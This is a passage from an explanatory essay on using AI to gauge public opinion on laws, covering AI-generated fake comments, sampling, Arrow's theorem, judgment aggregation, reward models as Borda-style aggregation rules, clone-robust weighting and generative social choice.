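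Online comments also let people who cannot easily attend a meeting take part. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* mentions carers, shift workers and people with disabilities. Kelly Hickler, a planner interviewed for the article, suggests asking only for a postcode, because fear of data leaks may keep people away. But anyone can look up a local postcode, so this would stop only careless cheats. The air quality agency in Southern California is considering human verification for every comment.

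California has also tried to deal with the problem through SB 1159. The original bill defined words such as "person" and "member of the public" in several laws on public participation to exclude AI systems, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026). The governor approved the bill on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). A California Assembly analysis records an objection from Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition that the bill creates barriers to participation but does little about fraud. The analysis also proposed amendments to protect people's right to use AI in preparing their own comments.

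The definition lets an agency ignore a comment that it knows came from an AI system acting alone. It would have helped little against the fake comments in the net neutrality case, which carried human names, or in finding out who really sent the letters in Southern California.

The bill's author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, told Planning Magazine that public comment used to take some effort, which showed officials that people cared, and that AI could reduce that effort to zero. A tedious form would restore some of the effort, but it would be a greater obstacle to a parent with two jobs than to software that can fill in forms.

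### Choosing the sample in advance

A pollster who draws names at random from a list of the town's residents does not have to decide which volunteers are real, because made-up residents are not on the list. If the car park's owner secretly paid ten of the 1,000 residents to oppose the ban, a random sample of 100 would contain only one of them on average, and he could not know which one. Westwood thinks polls that sample by address are probably immune to his agent. *Public opinion trends in American society* similarly says that the danger is much greater when an AI can opt into a survey than when researchers choose the participants beforehand, and that face-to-face interviews almost remove the problem. Someone who answers at home might still ask a chatbot what to say.

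Random sampling is expensive, and it gives weaker protection if most of the people chosen don't reply, because self-selection then returns. It also gives 900 of the town's residents no opportunity to speak. A resident who has lived beside the car park for 30 years may still feel unheard, even if the sample statistically represents people like her. Random sampling also protects only the count, so if a misleading advertising campaign has changed residents' minds, the sample will accurately reflect the changed opinions. Those who would count only considered judgements would address this by giving the sample balanced information before asking.

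### Weighing arguments instead of counting them

US agencies already have a legal reason to give more weight to the arguments in public comments than to the number of comments. Marcum and Paine (2026) note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law on rulemaking does not require agencies to consider the volume of comments. Courts do expect agencies to respond to substantive points, and may overturn a rule if an agency doesn't. On this approach, 20,000 copies of a complaint about the cost of water heaters would count as one complaint, so paying for extra copies would achieve nothing.

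The difficulty is finding the useful comments among the rest. Livermore, Eidelman and Grom call this the haystack problem in *Computationally Assisted Regulatory Participation* (2018). They found that even a basic text-analysis tool was useful, though imperfect, for separating more substantive from less substantive comments on the US Environmental Protection Agency's plan to limit greenhouse gas emissions from power plants. Current language models should do this much better.

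Weighing arguments also makes it easier to accept anonymous comments. The council can check a comment about the clinic's step-free entrance without knowing whether a patient, a lobbyist or a bot wrote it. Claims about private experience are harder to check. When a commenter says that an earlier closure cost her shop a third of its sales, her comment is evidence only if she is a real person who has a shop.

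But this remedy no longer measures approval. A machine that weighed arguments could list the best reasons for and against the car ban without learning that 55 per cent of residents supported it. Someone who believes in equal authority would object that weighing arguments gives more influence to people who can write a good one or hire a lawyer to do it. Livermore and colleagues also want agencies to look for themes across the comments, which they could miss by considering each comment separately, but find that agencies have little legal incentive to look for them.

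AI can produce arguments as well as signatures. In 2019 a Harvard student submitted nearly 1,000 comments written by GPT-2, an early, weak language model, to a US government consultation on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Tech Policy Press reports that volunteers could not tell them from real ones. A current model could write 1,000 different objections to the car ban, each with a plausible detail about a street or a business. The machine could group objections that made the same point, but somebody would still have to check the details, and walking to the clinic to see whether its entrance is blocked takes much longer than inventing the claim.

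## What is lost when conflicting opinions become one score

Even if nobody cheats, everybody takes part, and each person gives an honest and considered ranking, an AI would still need an aggregation rule to turn the rankings into a verdict, and the choice of rule can decide which law wins. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. The voters could be members of a regional council deciding whether to close a town centre to cars every day, on Saturdays, or not at all.

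| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Every day | Saturdays | Open |
| 4 | Every day | Open | Saturdays |
| 9 | Saturdays | Open | Every day |
| 4 | Open | Every day | Saturdays |
| 2 | Open | Saturdays | Every day |

The Borda rule gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Leaving the centre open wins with 25 points, ahead of Saturday closure with 24 and daily closure with 20. An instant runoff eliminates leaving the centre open, because it has the fewest first places, and transfers its six votes to those members' next choices. Daily closure then beats Saturday closure by 12 to 11.

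Ranked pairs, another well-known rule, compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer daily closure to Saturday closure (12 to 11), Saturday closure to staying open (13 to 10), and staying open to daily closure (15 to 8). No ranking can match all three majorities, so the rule drops the narrowest one, and Saturday closure wins. The same ballots therefore produce a different winner under each of the three rules.

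### Arrow's theorem

Majorities can form a cycle like this with only three voters. Suppose three councillors rank the same options:

- Ana: every day, Saturdays, open
- Ben: Saturdays, open, every day
- Cara: open, every day, Saturdays

Cara would rather keep the road open, but if the town has to buy barriers, she thinks they should stay up all week. Two of the three prefer daily closure to Saturday closure, two prefer Saturday closure to an open road, and two prefer an open road to daily closure. Whatever the council chooses, a majority would prefer another option. If the councillors vote on two options and then compare the winner with the third, the third always wins, so the chair can get any result by choosing the order.

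In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that this is not just a defect of majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that an aggregation rule might have to meet:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces a collective ranking, which may contain ties but not cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
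- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the collective ranking always follows.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are more than two options. Majority voting can produce cycles, and the Borda rule breaks the fourth condition. The theorem shows that every rule can fail, not that it will fail often or badly, so the political scientist William Riker seems to go too far in concluding that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. The theorem also doesn't cover a vote between one bill and the present law, where majority rule works well, but a machine that scores every bill on one scale always has more than two options.

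Cycles become impossible if people's preferences are similar enough in structure. If Cara decided that Saturday closure was better than daily closure, each councillor would have a favourite number of closed days and like an option less the further it was from that number. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have such preferences, majority voting never cycles and the middle voter's favourite wins. Here, Saturday closure would win because Ben is the middle voter. The encyclopedia cites evidence that deliberation sometimes moves preferences towards this pattern, which is a reason to let people discuss a bill before counting their views. Discussion will help less if versions of the bill also differ in cost and exemptions, since people may not agree on which version lies in the middle.

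A council could also accept the cycle and choose at random. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a maximal lottery, which gives each option a probability such that no other lottery would beat it, on average, in a majority comparison. For Ana, Ben and Cara, each option gets one chance in three. This suits a chatbot, which can give different answers to different users. But a town needs one rule for its road, and residents may find it hard to respect a law chosen at random.

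### When people agree on the reasons but not the verdict

Asking people for their reasons as well as their rankings creates another difficulty. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) begins with three judges who must find a defendant liable if he had a valid contract and broke it. One judge thinks the contract was valid but the defendant did not break it. Another thinks the contract was not valid, but that the defendant did what it would have forbidden. The third thinks it was valid and he broke it. A majority accepts each condition for liability, but only one judge finds him liable.

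The same can happen with a law. Suppose the residents of a town agree that a car ban is justified only if pollution is a serious danger, a ban would reduce it and the shops could bear the cost. They divide into three equal groups:

| Group | Serious danger? | Would a ban reduce it? | Could the shops bear it? | Pass the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
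| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Two-thirds of residents answer yes to each question about the reasons for the ban, but nobody supports the ban itself. An AI that learned from these answers would recommend the ban, while one that learned from residents' opinions of the ban itself would reject it. More data would not make the two systems agree, because neither has made a measurement error.

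List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective judgements if it accepts any consistent set of individual judgements and treats all people alike and all questions alike. A companion paper, also called *Aggregating sets of judgments*, compares this theorem with Arrow's and finds that the two are related but neither follows trivially from the other.

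One solution is to give some questions priority. A machine could count opinions on the three reasons and deduce the verdict from them, but here the result would be a law that everyone opposes. This method is hard to defend when the law mainly affects the people who voted. It is easier to defend in a court, which owes the defendant a decision that its reasons support. If the machine counted only verdicts, it would reject the law, as all the residents want, but the council could not explain the rejection with any reason that most residents accept.

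Giving priority to the reasons also gives power to whoever writes the questions. If the survey combined the first two questions into "Would a ban reduce a serious danger?", only group 1 would answer yes, and the machine would reject the ban even though no resident had changed her mind.

List and Pettit also consider letting discussion bring people's judgements closer together, and giving one person authority to resolve contradictions. Discussion may not produce enough agreement, and the person with authority would have more say than anyone else.

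### Why a reward model ranks laws by Borda score

Developers usually describe a reward model as a statistical estimate of what people prefer. When people disagree, it is also an aggregation rule, and Halpern and colleagues explain which one. For an option x, the Borda score is

Borda(x) = the average, over all rivals z, of the share of people who prefer x to z

A standard reward model ranks options in the order of their Borda scores if it has unlimited data and can give each option any score, and if every pair of options is equally likely to be compared.

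The proof depends on how training ends. The model uses the difference between two options' scores to predict how often people will choose one over the other. Training raises an option's score if it wins more often in the data than the model predicts, and lowers it if it wins less often. Training stops when each option's predicted average win rate equals its real one. If this average covers every option, including the option itself (counted as a tie), the predicted rate depends only on the option's own score and rises with it. So an option with a higher real win rate must end up with a higher score.

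So a law's score can depend on which other laws are on the list. Suppose 100 voters in a neighbouring town compare three bills: A closes the centre every day, B closes it on Saturdays and C closes it on Sunday mornings. Seventy rank A over B over C, and thirty rank B over C over A.

A comes first with a Borda score of 0.70, because it wins 70 per cent of its comparisons with each rival. B scores 0.65, because it wins 30 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of those with C.

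Now somebody adds a near-copy of C that starts ten minutes later. Voters feel the same about it as about C. A's score stays at 0.70, but B's becomes (0.30 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.77, so B comes first even though 70 per cent of voters still prefer A to B.

Before the copy is added, the model's fitted scores imply that 54 per cent of voters prefer A to B. Afterwards they imply 43 per cent. One score per bill cannot reproduce all the real percentages, so training finds a compromise between them, and adding the copy gives B's large wins over Sunday closures more influence on that compromise.

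Adding the copy changed the winner to B, even though the voters and the two leading bills stayed the same. No voter puts B last, whereas thirty put A last. Halpern and colleagues note that options with broad support do well under the Borda rule and polarising ones do badly, although critics object that this favours bland options. If broad acceptability is a reason to choose B, it was equally a reason before the copy was added, so it does not justify the change.

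An engineer who means only to tidy up noisy data could also change which bill wins. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace each split in opinion with the majority's choice before training. The model then ranks options by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote, which is known as the Copeland rule. A beats every rival with or without the copy, so it would stay first. But this method treats a majority of 51 per cent the same as one of 99 per cent.

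Real reward models have a further weakness because they compute scores from an option's text or features and cannot set each score separately. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a model that multiplies features by weights can score one option above another that everyone prefers. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so training may get a unanimous comparison wrong to fit many others better. Unanimity is rare, but standard voting rules follow it when it occurs.

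### Removing the effect of near-copies

A language model that drafts the options is likely to produce near-copies, because it may express the same idea in many ways. People trying to influence the result could also submit near-copies. In the example, supporters of Saturday closure would gain by submitting more versions of the Sunday bill, which looks less suspicious than submitting copies of their own bill.

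In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang propose giving less weight to options that resemble others. They treat all possible options as points in a space and weight each option on the list by the share of the space closer to it than to any other listed option. A near-copy then mostly splits its original's weight instead of adding to it. If C and its copy each count half, B's Borda score returns to 0.65 and A wins again. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with this weighting, adding a sufficiently close copy barely changes the scores.

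Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to play three types of reader who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under standard training, adding near-copies to the data changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art. With the weighting, the scores stayed roughly the same. They note that this one case does not show how often near-copies cause problems in practice.

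With laws, it is hard to decide what counts as a copy. Procaccia and colleagues assume that people feel almost the same about similar options, and they measured similarity with a numerical representation of the text. Two car bans could differ only in a clause exempting disabled drivers, yet some residents would support one and oppose the other. Treating them as copies would reduce the weight of a real choice. Someone would have to decide which differences matter, and that person could affect the verdict.

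### How strongly people feel

In the town of 1,000 residents, most people support the car ban, but more opponents than supporters feel strongly about it. If a mild view is worth 1 point and a strong view 5, the bill's total is +20, but if a strong view is worth 7, the total is −20. The vote is 550 to 450 either way, so counting votes can't settle which total is right.

Choices between options reveal little more about how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each person makes only one comparison, a population that hardly cares can produce the same data as one divided between two passionate camps. The problem gets worse as people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks the option she prefers, however slightly, gives no sign of how much she prefers it. If she wavered, her choices would show that the difference is small to her.

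Halpern and colleagues also report how much this missing information can reduce people's average benefit. They let each person's benefit from an option range from 0 to 1, then divide the best option's average benefit by that of the option a rule chooses. The worst possible ratio grows with β, the measure of how reliably people choose what they value. When β is large, no rule that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a ratio below about β/2. A maximal lottery achieves about β/2, while the ratio for a standard reward model's winner can be about twice as large or larger. These are worst cases, so the usual loss may be much smaller.

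Collecting more information helps. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out which types of voter exist and how common each type is. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel, or a pollster could ask them. But if strong views count for more, people have a reason to exaggerate. If strong views are worth 5 points, only six mild opponents would need to claim strong feelings to turn the bill's total negative, whereas 51 supporters would have to switch sides to defeat it in an ordinary vote.

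Arrow thought that adding up different people's strength of feeling made no sense, because there is no common unit for measuring it. Yet most people would agree that a resident who can no longer reach the clinic loses more than one who has to walk further to the bakery. A council could compare those losses without asking how upset either resident is, but it would then be judging the bill's effects, at least in part, instead of only counting approval.

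Even with perfect measurements of how much each person benefits, an AI would still need a rule for combining them into one score. Halpern and colleagues compare an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Adding the benefits gives both options the same total, but multiplying them gives the equal division a higher score, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Choosing between adding and multiplying therefore means deciding how much equality matters.

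### Keeping more than one score

A machine could preserve disagreement by keeping several scores for each law. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend this for conflicts among one person's values, and developers can also do it for conflicts between people. One common method sorts people into groups, by demographics or by how they answer, and trains a reward model for each group. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that finds a small set of models whose combined choices match the percentages in the data, without sorting people into groups.

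Two models would be enough in the neighbouring town. One, with a weight of 70 per cent, would rank A over B over C, and the other, with a weight of 30 per cent, would rank B over C over A. Together they would reproduce every real comparison exactly, and adding a near-copy of C would change neither ranking. The council would learn that 70 per cent prefer daily closure and that the rest like it least, but to choose a bill it would still have to decide how much the minority's objection should count.

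Another approach is to report people's views as a short list of statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) aims for a list that represents opinions in proportion to how common they are. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. By the paper's test, a list is fair if it ignores no group of 20 or more. It ignores a group if all the members would rate the same other statement at or above a certain level, but each rates their assigned statement below that level.

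Their system builds the list one statement at a time. A language model drafts several candidates and predicts how each participant would rate them. The system picks the candidate whose twentieth-highest rating is best and assigns it to the 20 people who like it most. It then repeats the process with the remaining participants. If the drafts and predictions were perfect, the finished list would always pass the test.

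Fish and colleagues tried this on abortion policy. They asked 100 US residents to explain their views in writing, and the system, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, produced five statements. Three supported abortion rights and one opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 residents then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each one to make the average rating as high as possible. Eighty-four people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

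That is a good result on a subject that deeply divides Americans, but the method may explain only part of it. When the researchers simply gave GPT-4o everyone's answers and asked for five statements, 78 people chose one of the top two ratings. The largest group with a shared complaint did shrink, from nine people to five, but both numbers are below the 20 needed to fail the test. The researchers could check only for complaints involving the ten statements that people had rated, not every statement someone might write.

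Fish and colleagues say the system still needs protection against malicious input and against biases in the language model. For important decisions, they suggest letting participants vote on each other's statements as well as the system's. If so many people prefer a participant's statement to the system's that the list must have left out their views, the organisers would reject the list. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), presents PROSE, a tool that needs only the desired length of the list and some text about each person.

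The length of the list affects who gets represented. If the town's council asks for five statements, each represents 200 residents, so the 100 strong opponents of the car ban are too few to be guaranteed one. With ten statements, each would represent 100 residents, and the opponents would be guaranteed one if they agreed on what it should say. The council would also still need a rule for deciding whether to pass the ban, because a list with three statements for it and two against would only describe the town's opinions.

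### Limits that no majority may cross

Looking only at preferences can also hide what makes a law unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men, Peter and Paul, who each want more money for themselves. Paul would support a law that takes a little money from Peter and gives it to him, and Peter would oppose it, whether Peter is rich and Paul is poor or the reverse. An AI that considered only their preferences would have to judge the law the same way in both cases, although in the first it helps a poor man and in the second it makes a poor man poorer.

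Changing the aggregation rule would not have helped the Chinese in California either. In the referendum of 1879, each vote against exclusion would have had to count about 175 times as much as a vote for it to change the result. Keeping several scores would have shown that a few voters opposed exclusion, but it would not have protected anyone. The Chinese needed a limit on what the majority could do to them, such as a rule that no law may deny people rights because of their ethnicity. A machine could apply such limits first and score only the bills that meet them.

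The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that limits of this kind can conflict even with unanimous preferences. In a simplified version of his best-known example, Edith and Max live in a town with one copy of a shocking novel. Edith most wants nobody to read it, but she would rather read it herself than let Max enjoy it. Max most wants Edith to read it, because he thinks it would do her good. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last choice is for nobody to read it.

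If people have a right to choose what they read, Max's preference makes his reading the book better than nobody reading it, and Edith's makes nobody reading it better than her reading it. But both of them prefer Edith reading it to Max reading it. These three judgements form a cycle, so a machine has to override either somebody's right or a preference that everyone shares. A defender of rights can reply that Edith's wish to keep the book from Max should not count, but excluding it requires a moral standard for deciding which preferences count.

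Treating rights as limits also takes power from majorities, including those that are right. Somebody has to write the limits and decide what they mean, and judges share many of the prejudices of their time. The US Supreme Court struck down the food stamp rule aimed at hippies, but in 1889 it upheld a law excluding Chinese workers. An AI trained in 1890 on the court's decisions could have learned that such a law was within the limits.

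Most disputes about laws don't involve such limits, or involve them only in part. For example, a right of access might require the town to let disabled residents drive to the clinic. If the council exempted them from the car ban, that right would no longer rule out the ban, and the choice between daily and Saturday closure would again depend on the aggregation rule.
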